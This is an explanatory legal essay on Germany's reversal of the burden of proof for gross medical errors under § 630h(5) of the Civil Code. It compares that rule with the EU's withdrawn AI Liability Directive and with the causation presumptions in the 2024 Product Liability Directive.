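# The German burden reversal for gross medical error as a model for AI liability

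## What does the German rule say, and when does it apply?

In German civil law, a patient who claims damages from a doctor must normally prove that a treatment error caused the injury. If the patient proves that the error was gross (*grober Behandlungsfehler*), the doctor must instead prove that it did not cause the injury, and loses on this point if the question stays open. An error is gross if it clearly breaches established medical rules and is not understandable from an objective medical standpoint. German courts developed the rule over several decades, and parliament wrote it into § 630h(5) of the Civil Code in 2013.

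People harmed by an AI system can face a similar problem of proof. In response, the European Commission proposed presumptions of causation in its 2022 AI Liability Directive, which it has since withdrawn, and the EU adopted others in the 2024 Product Liability Directive. These differ from the German rule in what triggers them and what the court presumes, so the comparison depends on the German rule's details.

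### What a patient ordinarily has to prove

The burden of proof determines which party loses when a fact remains unproven at the end of the trial. The standard of proof determines how sure the court must be before it treats a fact as proven. In Germany, each party bears the burden of proving the facts that support its own side of the case. Katzenmeier notes in *Beweislast* that the drafters of the Civil Code thought this rule so obvious that they left it out of the final text. Under this rule, a patient must prove that the doctor made an error, that the patient suffered an injury, and that the error caused the injury.

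The standard of proof is high. Under section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, an assertion is proved if the judge holds it to be true. The Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, has for decades read this as requiring a degree of certainty that is usable in practical life and "silences doubts without completely excluding them". Katzenmeier (2026), in a statement for the health committee of the German parliament, explains that the patient need not supply scientific proof and that the judge may ignore doubts that rest on purely theoretical possibilities. But showing that the patient's account is more likely than not, which would suffice in the United States and Britain, is not enough in Germany.

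Causation is usually the hardest of the three to prove. An expert can compare the treatment with accepted practice, and doctors can examine the injury, but nobody observed what would have happened to this particular patient under correct treatment. Ahmadi, in *Grundzüge des Arzthaftungsrechts*, attributes the patient's difficulty to a lack of medical knowledge and to the fact that people's bodies react differently to treatment. If the patient was already ill, the illness is also a plausible cause of the injury. Kvirkvia (2025), in *Allocating the Burden of Proof in Medical Liability*, adds late arrival at the hospital and lost evidence, and observes that expert reports seldom reach a definite conclusion.

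### What § 630h(5) changes

Under the paragraph's first sentence, the court presumes that a gross error caused the patient's injury to life, body or health if an error of that kind can in principle cause that kind of injury. The second sentence extends the presumption to a doctor who failed to obtain or preserve a medically necessary finding in time, for example by not ordering an X-ray. This extension applies if the finding would probably have called for further measures and omitting those measures would have been a gross error. One English translation of the Code, *Title 8. Service contract and similar contracts*, uses the phrase "sufficient certainty" here, which sounds stricter than the German *Wahrscheinlichkeit* (probability).

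Under both sentences, the court presumes only the causal link, so the patient still has to prove the error and the facts that make it gross. Under § 630h(1), the court can presume the error itself when a risk that the doctor could fully control has materialised. Section 630h covers only claims under a treatment contract. When a patient sues in tort, the courts reach the same result through their own case law, which they originally developed mainly for tort claims.

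### When an error is gross

Under the test of the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), an error is gross if the doctor clearly violated proven rules of treatment or secure medical knowledge, and if the error is no longer understandable from an objective medical standpoint because it simply must not happen to a doctor. A breach of the standard of care is therefore not enough. But the patient does not need to find a written guideline that the doctor ignored. *Arzthaftung* (BGH, 2011) counts the elementary ground rules that doctors in each specialty take for granted as secure medical knowledge.

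Although "gross" suggests gross negligence, the BGH looks only at the objective medical quality of the error and not at the doctor's degree of fault, as Katzenmeier points out. A personal excuse, such as exhaustion at the end of a long shift, therefore does not turn a gross error into a simple one. The trial judge classifies the error, but must base that decision on what the medical expert has told the court.

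Kvirkvia cites, as an example of a gross error, a 1996 case from the Stuttgart Higher Regional Court in which a doctor failed to diagnose meningitis although the patient showed clear symptoms. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *VI ZR 34/03* (2004), the courts found only a simple error. The doctors had examined a patient who complained of pain on walking after an accident, but they did not order an X-ray that would have revealed a broken pelvis.

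### From the error to full compensation

Once the patient has proved a gross error and an injury, the reversal also requires that the error be generally capable of causing that kind of injury. This threshold is low. In the 2004 judgment, the Bundesgerichtshof held that the error need not make the injury likely, or even suggest itself as the cause. The Bundesgerichtshof (2012) went further and applied the reversal even though the injury was not yet known in medicine as a possible consequence of the error at the time of treatment.

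If the error passes this test, the court presumes that it caused the primary injury, meaning the first harm to life, body or health. To rebut the presumption, the doctor must prove that the error did not cause the injury, again to the full conviction of the court. Raising serious doubts about causation is not enough. German lawyers therefore treat the statutory presumption and the older, judge-made burden reversal as equivalent, and Katzenmeier notes that they have the same effect.

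An invented case shows how much depends on whether an error is classified as gross. A patient comes to a doctor with an infected knee. Such patients always lose the use of the joint if untreated, but 40 out of 100 keep it if they get the right antibiotics on the first day. The doctor sends the patient home untreated, the patient loses the use of the joint, and the damage comes to €100,000. The probability that the error caused the loss is therefore 40%.

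If the error was simple, the patient must convince the court that antibiotics would have saved the joint. A 40% probability is far too low, so the patient gets nothing. If the error was gross, the doctor must convince the court that the joint would have been lost even with antibiotics. The doctor can show only a 60% probability, which is also too low, so the patient gets the full €100,000. German law has no rule for awarding €40,000, because compensation for a proven injury is all or nothing.

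Among a hundred such patients, the missing antibiotics cause 40 to lose the joint, a loss of €4 million. The doctors pay nothing if the errors were simple but €10 million if they were gross, including compensation for 60 patients who would have lost the joint even with correct treatment. Real cases rarely have such clean figures, and German courts set no fixed percentage at which a judge counts as convinced. But liability does jump from nothing to full compensation.

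### Where the reversal stops

The BGH recognises three situations in which a gross error does not shift the burden, and in each of them the doctor has to prove the facts that bring the exception into play:

- A causal link between the error and the injury is extremely unlikely.
- The injury came from a different risk than the one that made the error gross.
- The patient's own conduct prevented recovery and did as much as the doctor's error to make the course of events impossible to reconstruct.

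The last of these does not cover every doubt about what the patient would have done. Kvirkvia describes a 2022 BGH case about a woman whose waters had broken seven weeks early. The hospital had not told her about the risks or the need to report pain at once. She felt pain from about 11 in the morning and mentioned it some two hours later. Her child was born without breathing or heart activity. The court held that uncertainty about whether she would have followed proper advice was not enough to refuse the reversal.

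The reversal covers the link between the error and the primary injury, but does not automatically extend to later harm resulting from that injury. In the knee example, the primary injury is the loss of the joint. If the patient later develops back trouble and blames it on the stiff leg, the patient has to prove that connection. The standard of proof is lower, however, because § 287 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires only a predominant probability.

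### How a missing X-ray can lead to the same result

The BGH's 2004 judgment is the leading case on the reversal. It also shows how the second sentence of § 630h(5) works, although that sentence was enacted nine years later. The claimant had a motorcycle accident on 10 May 1998. The hospital found broken ribs, a broken vertebra and a broken shoulder blade, but missed a fracture of the pelvic ring. After about a month of bed rest, the staff got her walking without the crutches that would have taken weight off her pelvis. She reported pain the next day. The doctors examined her but did not order an X-ray, and they discharged her on 17 June. Another practice discovered the fracture on 3 July. It had healed with a slight displacement, and a later report found a pseudarthrosis, where the broken bone had not knit together properly.

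She sought at least €20,451.68 for pain and suffering and a declaration that the defendants must cover future losses. The appeal court in Braunschweig awarded her €3,000 for avoidable pain and delayed healing up to 3 July. It refused the rest because the medical expert had estimated a probability of up to 90% that an earlier diagnosis would have changed nothing. The court added that fractures of this kind often heal badly even with faultless treatment.

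The Bundesgerichtshof set this aside. The failure to take an X-ray was only a simple error, but an X-ray would have shown the fracture, and having the patient keep walking without crutches despite that finding would have been a gross error. That was enough to reverse the burden of proof for the pseudarthrosis and the lasting pain as well. Because the doctors took no X-ray, no one could tell whether the fracture would have healed badly even with the right diagnosis. Ahmadi calls this a fictitious gross error, since the doctors never had the finding and so never actually ignored it.

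Spickhoff, in *Die Reform der Arzthaftung im europäischen Umfeld*, separates two causal links. The patient has to prove the first, between the missing test and the missed diagnosis, by showing that the test would, with sufficient probability, have produced a serious finding. The court presumes the second, between the failure to react and the injury. The Bundesgerichtshof (2011) restated the conditions for a simple failure to test in the same way, including the requirement that ignoring the finding be generally capable of causing the injury. If the failure to test is itself gross, the first sentence of § 630h(5) applies directly.

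The appeal court had found a causal link unlikely, but not entirely unlikely, so the BGH held that the exception for extremely unlikely links did not apply. It sent the case back for a new hearing, so the judgment does not show what the claimant finally received. Spickhoff nevertheless reads it as showing that a 90% probability against causation, the figure the expert gave, does not rebut the presumption. On that reading, the knee patient's doctor, with 60%, would fall well short of rebutting it.

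### From case-by-case easing to a fixed rule

The reversal is older than the 2004 judgment. By 1962 the BGH was already applying the rule from medical cases to a claim against a swimming instructor. In the 1970s the court loosened it. In a 1972 case about incomplete medical records, the judges introduced the phrase "easing of proof up to a reversal of the burden", and by 1978 they were using it for gross errors too. The trial court was to assess how far the doctor's failings had obscured the causes of the injury, and ease the patient's task of proof accordingly. It remained unclear what easing short of a full reversal meant. Commentators variously took it to mean a lower standard of proof, easier use of inferences from typical events, or the court's power to question the patient as a witness.

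*Verstoß gegen die ärztliche Befunderhebungspflicht* (1995), a case report in a medical law journal, shows how the graded approach could affect a patient. An appeal court had reversed the burden even though it thought the doctor probably could not have prevented the harm. The BGH disagreed that the error was gross and overturned the judgment. The report also criticizes the appeal court for ordering a full reversal when the chance of avoiding the harm was so small.

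The Braunschweig court relied on the same approach when it rejected most of the motorcyclist's claim, and the BGH used her case in 2004 to abandon it. A gross error capable of causing the injury now generally reverses the burden of proof, and the trial judge may not substitute something weaker. The BGH reasoned that parties and their lawyers must be able to estimate the risk of a lawsuit before they start it, and that discretion over the burden of proof would endanger the equal application of the law. The judge still has some discretion in deciding whether the error was gross, and many cases now depend on that decision.

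Parliament kept this solution. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechte von Patientinnen und Patienten* (2012) proposed legislation partly because the essentials of medical liability were judge-made law, which patients could hardly know or invoke. The resulting Patients' Rights Act, which includes § 630h(5), came into force on 26 February 2013. The courts had already been reversing the burden for gross errors, as the legal newsletter JUS Letter (2013) noted shortly before the Act took effect. In July 2026 the Greens drew up a bill to amend the Act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Patientenrechtegesetzes* (Heitmann, Gumnior and colleagues, 2026).

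An earlier Green motion, on which the health committee heard experts in March 2026, called for a lower standard of proof for causation in medical cases. Supporters of such a change have proposed wording that would make predominant probability enough and keep the gross-error rule. Katzenmeier opposed the change at the hearing, partly because a step from 49.9% to 50.1% would then decide the whole case. The lower standard would not help the knee patient after a simple error, since 40% still falls short. But it could help doctors who have made a gross error. Spickhoff argues that it would have to apply to their rebuttal as well, and on that basis the hospital in the 2004 case, with its 90%, would have won.

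## Why should a serious error shift the burden, and does the reason reach beyond medicine?

The BGH justifies the reversal by the effect of a gross error on the evidence. After a failed treatment, the injury may be due to any of several causes, such as the illness, the patient's constitution or the doctor's mistake. In the court's view, a gross error widens or shifts the range of possible causes and makes it especially hard to establish afterwards what happened. Under the principle of good faith, the doctor then may not insist that the patient prove causation in full, and the reversal makes up for the added difficulty. Parliament adopted the same reason when it enacted § 630h(5).

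The reason fits the motorcyclist's case, where the missing X-ray was the evidence she later needed. It fits some other gross errors less well. A tenfold overdose may leave a much clearer trace than a slightly wrong dose, yet it is more likely to reverse the burden.

### Objections to the court's reason

Katzenmeier makes the same point in general terms, arguing that simple errors can also widen the range of possible causes, perhaps more than gross ones, because they are rarely obvious and their effects are often harder to determine. Schiemann, another critic, argues that the duty to avoid serious errors exists to protect the patient's health, not to prevent problems of proof.

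If the burden shifted only because serious errors obscure causes, the shift should depend on how far the error obscured them. The BGH's graded approach came close to this, but the court gave it up in 2004 for the sake of predictability. In 1980, Dunz, a federal judge who influenced the court's case law on medical liability, had admitted that he knew no more rational justification than fairness. He thought it was sometimes simply unfair to demand a mostly impossible proof from a patient whose doctor had made a gross error.

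Other critics, including Fleischer and Brüggemeier, object that the rule brings punishment into civil law. German law does not otherwise scale damages to the degree of fault. A slightly careless defendant owes as much as a reckless one, so it is unclear why the burden of proof should depend on how bad the error was. The BGH's test is objective and ignores personal blame, which rebuts the charge that the court means to punish. But the effect can still resemble punishment, as when the doctors in the knee example paid €10 million for €4 million of harm.

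The line between gross and simple errors is also uncertain. Gutmann (2021), in *Stärkung und Weiterentwicklung der Patientenrechte in Deutschland*, an opinion for a German welfare association, accepts that judges can only decide case by case, comparing each error with clear examples. As a partial remedy, he suggests that if the medical expert finds an error and sees concrete signs that it was gross, the doctor should have to prove that it was not gross.

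Gutmann illustrates how often this classification decides a case with figures that the judge Thomas Steiner published in 2009. They cover the medical liability chamber of a Munich court, which closed about 230 cases a year. More than half of the claims failed because the patient could not prove an error. Causation could be clearly proved or ruled out in only about 5% of cases. In the remaining 40% or so, the burden of proof decided the outcome, and the patient could win only if the court found a gross error.

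The all-or-nothing result makes the uncertainty worse. In 2014 a Cologne court rejected a claim although the probability that correct treatment would have prevented the harm was 50 to 70%. In a 1998 case from Hamm, surgeons had left a broken piece of metal forceps in a patient's body, and even a 90% chance that proper treatment would have succeeded did not prove causation. The motorcyclist, by contrast, still benefited from the reversal although the expert put the probability that the error had not caused the harm at up to 90%.

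### Duties and control of the risk

Katzenmeier would keep the reversal, but he thinks fairness alone is too weak to justify it. In his view, the risk of failed proof should depend on each side's duties under the substantive law. He thinks courts must consider whether the doctor increased the danger to the patient and whether the doctor could control the course of events. Otherwise, courts would use the law of evidence to make doctors answer for the success of a treatment, which doctors do not promise.

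This reasoning explains why a doctor may have to bear the uncertainty, and it sets an outer limit. It explains less well why the burden stays with the patient after a simple error, since simple errors also increase the danger and happen within the doctor's control. Gross errors may typically increase the danger more, but the BGH does not require that the error made the injury likely, so the courts do not test whether a particular gross error did so. Katzenmeier calls for carefully assessing all the relevant criteria together, which brings back some of the unpredictability that the BGH wanted to remove.

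### From doctors to farriers

The rule has spread beyond medicine, even though the court's reason for it is weak. In 1962 the BGH applied it to a swimming instructor whose pupil had drowned, because the instructor's duties, like a doctor's, served to protect another person's life and health. In 2000 it applied the rule to a midwife who had not called a doctor although the recording of the baby's heartbeat was recognisably abnormal. Since 2013, § 630h has directly covered midwives, physiotherapists and others who promise medical treatment by contract. It does not cover pharmacists, vets or nursing care, but the courts have not treated that as preventing them from applying the rule there.

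The Higher Regional Court in Cologne extended the rule in August 2013 to a pharmacist who had dispensed a medicine despite an obvious error in the doctor's prescription. The court saw no qualitative difference between the two errors and thought it would be plainly unjust for the doctor to be liable while the pharmacist escaped liability because of the burden of proof. It also pointed to the similar training of the two professions and to the complexity of medical processes, which affects both. The pharmacist's side withdrew its attempt to appeal, so the BGH did not rule on the case.

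On 10 May 2016 the BGH's sixth civil senate, the panel responsible for medical liability, extended the burden reversal for gross errors to vets (VI ZR 247/15). It reasoned that vets, like doctors, work on a living organism, which follows its own laws and is largely opaque. A vet can promise to try to heal an animal but cannot promise success, and a bad outcome does not by itself point to a mistake. A gross error therefore adds to an existing uncertainty and makes it even harder for the owner to prove the cause.

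Until then, as Katzenmeier observes, the BGH had always required the gross breach of a duty that protects another person's life and health. An injured animal is legally damaged property, so in 2008 a court in Koblenz had refused the reversal and treated the animal's owner like the owner of any other damaged thing. Four months after the BGH's judgment, the Cologne court applied the rule to a farrier because it found the interests at stake too similar to justify different treatment. It excluded hairdressers, tattooists and foot-care practitioners.

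A Berlin court went further in May 2016, reversing the burden of proof in a case about paramedics who had not taken a patient to emergency medical care. It held that they had acted within a doctor's field of competence. Katzenmeier criticizes the court for giving no reason for the reversal, not even the usual formula about the range of causes. In a 2007 case about paramedics, the Cologne court had insisted that the doctrine remain a narrow exception.

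The BGH refused to apply the rule to lawyers in 1994 and 1997. The refusal fits the older requirement of a duty to protect life and health, since a lawyer's mistake usually costs the client money. Such a client also needs the reversal less, because the lower standard of proof in § 287 already applies to causation for purely financial losses.

### The home emergency call case

The broadest extension came on 11 May 2017 from a different panel, the BGH's third civil senate (III ZR 92/16). The claimant was a customer of a home emergency call service. After an emergency call, its staff found him on the floor of his flat in a bad state. They sat him on a couch and left him alone without arranging for a doctor. Two days later, workers from his nursing service found him lying in the flat again. At the hospital, doctors diagnosed a stroke that was "no longer quite fresh", and soon afterwards he had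 another.

The claimant had several risk factors, so nobody could reconstruct in detail how his illness had developed, or how it would have developed with prompt care. The BGH ruled in his favour without deciding whether a doctor's visit on the first day would have prevented the lasting damage. It held that a person who grossly neglects a special professional or organisational duty that protects the life and health of others cannot in good faith leave the injured person with the uncertainty. The person who neglected the duty must prove that the error did not cause the harm, provided that errors of this kind are generally capable of causing such harm. The senate presented this as a continuation of the 1962 swimming case and of a later judgment on hospital nursing.

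In a law journal, Koch called the judgment consistent and appropriate, and agreed with the senate that the interests at stake were comparable to those in medical cases. If a doctor had left the same patient on the same couch, the reversal would probably have applied, and the patient would have faced the same difficulty of proof.

Katzenmeier and Mäsch object to extending the burden reversal beyond medicine. Katzenmeier argues that the burden should shift as a general rule only where proof is typically difficult, as in medical treatment, whereas breaches of professional duty in other fields make proof difficult only in individual cases. He also warns that the reversal could extend without limit, because § 241(2) of the Civil Code obliges the parties to every contract to respect each other's rights and interests. Mäsch calls the judgment a dangerous expansion of the case law. He argues that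 whether the illness could be reconstructed was a question of fact, unaffected by the gravity of the breach.

The warning about § 241(2) goes somewhat further than the judgment. The senate referred to a *special* professional or organisational duty, and a shopkeeper's ordinary duty to keep the floor dry need not count as one. But the senate did not define "special", and the case law now rests on two different ideas. The rule covers vets because living organisms are opaque, even though no human life is at stake. It covers swimming instructors and the emergency service because their job is to protect people. If either idea is enough on its own, the rule covers more cases than the courts have so far applied it to.

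### A lower standard of proof

Much of the pressure for the gross-error rule comes from the strict standard of proof, so lowering that standard would be a more direct remedy. The Greens, who are in opposition, demanded this in motion 21/3796, along with clearer responsibility for hospital management and independent medical experts. For the health committee's hearing on 25 March 2026, the governing parties invited professors from opposite sides of the debate, Gutmann for the Social Democrats and Katzenmeier for the Christian Democrats.

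The Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 37. Sitzung* (2026), the verbatim record of the hearing, includes an estimate by Jörg Heynemann, a lawyer specialising in medical cases, that 70 to 80% of cases with a proven simple error fail on causation. He described a patient left with a disfiguring scar after an operation. The expert found that the surgeon had used the wrong cutting technique and that this had very probably caused the scar. Courts dismiss such claims, but the patient would win under the proposed standard of predominant probability.

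Gutmann begins his legal argument with contract law. A client who sues a lawyer must fully prove the breach of duty, but § 287 sets a lower standard for proving that the breach caused a loss. He sees no reason to treat patients worse and points out that Austria and Switzerland already accept the lower standard. At the hearing he accused the BGH of acting outside the law and disobeying the parliament that passed the Patients' Rights Act. The Sozialverband Deutschland, the welfare association that had commissioned his opinion, took the same view of contract law.

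Katzenmeier (2026) replies that a medical claim is about an injury to health, whether the patient sues in contract or in tort, and that German law requires full proof of the cause of such an injury. He told the committee that the same applies to a customer who sues a gym over a training accident. Katzenmeier has the stronger argument about the present law. Gutmann wrote in 2021 that parliament had put the courts' approach into § 630h, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of disobedience, but Gutmann's case for changing the law does not depend on that charge.

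On policy, Katzenmeier doubts that courts can measure probabilities well enough, since experts usually offer only rough values and stating these as percentages would make them look more precise than they are. He also expects liability to grow and raise insurance premiums, which could endanger care in fields such as obstetrics. The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) argued that the courts had already created a balanced system with many forms of relief for patients. At the hearing, its representative warned that doctors would practise more defensively.

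The Greens' draft bill of July 2026 follows Gutmann's proposal closely. A new § 630h(6) would have the court decide causation under § 287, taking account of the existing presumptions. Heitmann and colleagues explain that the gross-error rule would remain but lose its central role. The draft does not specify whether doctors could also use the lower standard for their rebuttal, though Spickhoff argues that they must be allowed to. If they could, the knee patient would get nothing even after a gross error.

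Another clause in the draft is closer to the BGH's original reason than the gross-error rule is, because it applies when evidence has been obscured. If a doctor failed to tell the patient promptly about a recognisable error, and the patient showed that this silence made it substantially harder to find out what happened, the court would presume that the error caused the injury. The published text predates the bill's formal introduction, since it still has blanks for the date and number that parliament gives to a bill.

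### Compensation in proportion to probability

A lower standard of proof makes causation easier to establish, but the patient still recovers either everything or nothing. In a 2006 expert opinion for the German lawyers' congress, Gerhard Wagner instead proposed awarding a share of the damage equal to the probability that the error caused it. The knee patient would receive €40,000, whether the error was gross or simple. A hundred such patients would together receive €4 million, equal to the harm that the errors caused. Mäsch called for a similar solution in the emergency call case, with damages that reflect the lost chance of recovery.

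Supporters see this as a fair way to divide the uncertainty, which comes partly from the patient's illness and partly from the doctor's error. They argue that neither side should bear the whole risk, because nobody can find out what correct treatment would have achieved. The patient can receive some compensation without meeting the usual standard of proof, and the doctor does not pay for the entire injury.

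Katzenmeier rejects the idea, although he thinks a lower standard of proof would logically lead to it. He argues that if a 51% probability is enough to establish liability, awarding 100% of the damage is hard to justify. But he thinks partial awards would serve no one. A defendant who only possibly caused an injury has a legitimate interest in paying nothing, and a claimant who has proved the cause should receive everything. Since some doubt nearly always remains, partial awards would reduce compensation even for a claimant with a very strong case.

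His deeper objection is that the law would start compensating people for exposure to a risk, when its task is to make wrongdoers pay for harm they have caused. He argues that protecting people against misfortune is a matter for social insurance. Much the same objection applies to the gross-error rule, because it makes doctors pay in full for injuries they probably did not cause. Katzenmeier can defend the rule only if the doctor's duties and control of the risk justify that result.

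## How do the EU's presumptions of causation for AI compare with the German rule?

Under the German rule, the court presumes the whole link between a gross error and the patient's first injury. The presumption the Commission proposed for AI covered only part of the causal chain, but any relevant fault could trigger it. It never became law. The presumptions the EU did enact concern defective products, so they mostly affect manufacturers.

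The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), or AILD, dealt with fault-based claims outside contract for damage caused by an AI system. It left the definition of fault, the recoverable damage and the standard of proof to national law. A claimant usually has to show that somebody's mistake caused the system to produce a particular output. The Commission thought this could be excessively difficult because AI systems are complex, opaque and autonomous.

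### How Article 4 would have worked

In a hypothetical case, a shopping centre has an AI-controlled cleaning robot. The instructions require the operator to clean the robot's sensors every day so that it recognises people. The operator has not done so for a week. The robot fails to stop for a visitor, who breaks her hip. Nobody can tell whether the dirty sensors caused the accident or whether the software would have missed her anyway.

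Under Article 4, the visitor must first establish fault, meaning that the operator breached a duty of care under EU or national law that was directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. The breach need not be serious. Ignoring a safety instruction is enough, but failing to file documents with an authority is not.

The breach must also be reasonably likely, in the circumstances, to have influenced what the system did or failed to do. The European Commission set no percentage for "reasonably likely". Its example was a system that causes damage outside the area where it was allowed to operate. A case in which a system with dirty sensors failed to detect a pedestrian would probably pass the test too.

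Finally, the visitor has to prove that the robot's failure to stop caused the broken hip. If she might have slipped before the robot reached her, Article 4 does not help her, and a German court would have to be fully convinced that the collision caused the injury.

If she meets all these conditions, the court presumes that the dirty sensors made the robot fail to stop. The operator can rebut the presumption, for instance by proving that robots with clean sensors failed in the same way because of a software fault.

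The European Commission excluded from its presumption of causation cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then acted on it. It reasoned that a claimant could trace the damage to a human decision, as in any case without AI. A patient whose doctor followed a wrong AI diagnosis could not have used the presumption, although the German rule would apply if the doctor's own error was gross. The Commission's reasoning is sound for a claim against the doctor but weaker for a claim against the provider, because the patient would still have to show how the provider's mistake led to the wrong advice.

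### Providers, deployers and private users

The proposal had special rules for high-risk systems, which the EU's AI Act subjects to additional safety requirements. A claimant suing the provider of such a system had to prove one of five failings:

- The training, validation or test data did not meet the required quality.
- The system was not transparent enough.
- People could not oversee it effectively.
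- Its accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity was inadequate.
- The provider did not immediately correct, withdraw or recall it when necessary.

A claimant suing a deployer could prove that the deployer had not used or monitored the system according to the instructions, had failed to suspend it where appropriate, or had fed it data irrelevant to its purpose. The list of breaches for providers was closed, but the European Commission explained that a deployer's breaches of other duties under EU or national law could also count.

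The presumption did not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For other systems, probably including the cleaning robot, it applied only if the court found that proving the link was excessively difficult for the claimant. It applied to private users only if they had materially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or had failed to set those conditions although they were required and able to do so. It therefore did not apply to someone who bought a system and only switched it on for its intended purpose.

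### From withheld evidence to presumed causation

Article 3 would have let courts order providers and deployers to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. The claimant would have had to present enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the court would have had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. Refusing a request before the court became involved would not have triggered this presumption.

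The presumed breach then counted as fault under Article 4. Suppose a hospital refuses to hand over the logs that would show whether its staff monitored a high-risk system. The court presumes they did not. If poor monitoring is reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court also presumes that it did. The claimant has established fault and the causal link between fault and output without proving a mistake, but still has to prove that the output caused the harm. The hospital can rebut either presumption.

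The motorcyclist also benefited from a gap in the evidence, but her doctors had no X-ray to withhold, whereas Article 3 was aimed at a party that has the evidence and defies a court order to disclose it. The BGH justifies the German reversal on the ground that the error obscures the causes. That reasoning fits a defendant who withholds logs better than it fits many doctors who have made a gross error.

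### The link that Article 4 left open

Article 4 was easier to trigger than § 630h(5) because the fault did not have to be gross. But it applied only if the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, whereas the German rule requires only that the error be generally capable of causing the injury.

Article 4 covers only part of the causal chain, as the knee patient's case shows. If an automated system had sent the patient home and the clinic had ignored the instructions for monitoring it, Article 4 could have relieved the patient of proving that poor monitoring led to the wrong output. But the patient would still have had to prove that antibiotics would have saved the joint, and a 40% probability is not enough. Under the German rule, the same patient receives the full €100,000 after a gross error by a doctor.

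The European Commission insisted that its proposal did not reverse the burden of proof. It called rebuttable presumptions the "least interventionist tool" and feared that a reversal would expose companies to higher liability risks and slow the uptake of AI. Businesses had opposed a reversal in the consultation. Since German lawyers treat a rebuttable presumption and a burden reversal as equivalent in the medical rule, a German court would probably have treated Article 4 as a burden reversal for the one causal link it covered.

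In its proposal, the European Commission observed that presumptions are common in national liability systems and listed burden reversals among the available tools. It did not mention the German medical rule, and nothing in the proposal indicates that the Commission borrowed from German medical law. Member states could have kept rules more favourable to claimants, so the German rule would have survived alongside the directive.

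### Criticism and withdrawal

Gerhard Wagner (2022), in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, questions whether the EU needs the AILD at all. He points out that the AI Act places duties of care mainly on providers and only secondarily on deployers. Product liability law already covers providers as manufacturers. If deployers have few duties, claimants will seldom find a breach that triggers the presumption against a deployer.

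This objection is strongest for duties under the AI Act. But deployers also have general duties of care under national law, and the European Commission suggested that these might require them to choose a system suited to the task or to keep certain groups of people away from it. The presumption's usefulness against deployers would therefore have depended on how readily national courts recognised such duties and treated them as directly intended to prevent the damage.

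Wagner nevertheless welcomed the focus on manufacturers. In 2020 the European Parliament had called for strict liability (liability without fault) for operators of high-risk systems. Wagner objects that users are losing control over what these systems do, and compares the user of a self-driving car to a passenger on a bus. Wagner argues that people who cannot prevent harm by taking more care should not be strictly liable for it. The comparison is less convincing for a hospital, which selects a system, controls much of its input and can switch it off.

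Other critics thought the proposal too weak. The law professor Philipp Hacker called the Commission's approach to AI liability half-hearted because it relied mainly on disclosure and narrowly defined presumptions. In a 2025 study for the European Parliament, Andrea Bertolini argued for strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator liable to the victim. The Commission had considered strict liability in 2022 but postponed the question to a review five years after the directive took effect in national law, arguing that AI products capable of endangering the general public were not yet widely available.

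The Freiburg think tank cep doubted that the EU had the power to pass the directive. The European Commission relied on the EU's power to harmonise laws for the internal market. It cited AI strategies in Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal that mentioned initiatives on liability, and warned that companies could face 27 different regimes. But the directive would have left fault, damage and the standard of proof to national law and allowed national rules more favourable to claimants, so many differences between countries would have remained.

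On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the AILD for withdrawal in its annual work programme, explaining that no agreement was foreseeable. It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. It formally withdrew the AILD in October 2025.

### The presumptions that became law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (PLD), *Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 eases this burden with several rebuttable presumptions.

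The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered. It also presumes one if the claimant shows that the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. The court can also presume the defect itself in technically or scientifically complex cases. If the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, but faces excessive difficulties of proof despite disclosure, the court presumes whichever is too difficult to prove, or both.

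The knee patient could do better under these rules than under the AILD. If the automated system was defective because it did not recognise infected knees, the loss of the joint is probably the kind of damage that typically goes with the defect. The court would then presume that the defect caused the loss. The manufacturer could show only a 60% probability that the joint would have been lost anyway. That would not convince a German court, so the patient would receive full compensation. An ordinary defect may therefore reverse the burden of proof on causation for manufacturers, as only a gross error does for doctors.

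| | German rule, § 630h(5) | AILD, Article 4 (withdrawn) | PLD, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Gross treatment error, or a missed finding that would have led to one | Any fault, proven or presumed, in breach of a duty meant to prevent the damage | Defect, proven or presumed; in complex cases, excessive difficulty of proof |
| Threshold of likelihood | Error generally capable of causing the injury | Fault reasonably likely to have influenced the output | Damage typically consistent with the defect; in complex cases, a likely causal link |
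| Link presumed | From error to primary injury | From fault to AI output | From defect to damage |
| Who benefits | Patients injured in life, body or health | People and businesses harmed by an AI output | Individuals with personal injury, property damage or loss of private data |
| Rebuttal | Doctor proves that the error did not cause the injury | Provider or deployer disproves the link, for example by showing that the fault could not have caused the damage | Manufacturer disproves the presumed defect or causal link |

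Member states have to apply the directive from 9 December 2026. Germany does so through a new Product Liability Act, which applies from the same date, replaces the Act of 1989 and contains the presumptions in § 20. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Bundestag passed it on 8 October 2026 and that it was promulgated on 27 October. According to PwC's summary of the bill, *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026), the new law covers products placed on the market from 9 December, so the old law continues to govern earlier ones. Austria's parliament still had only a ministerial draft on 4 December.

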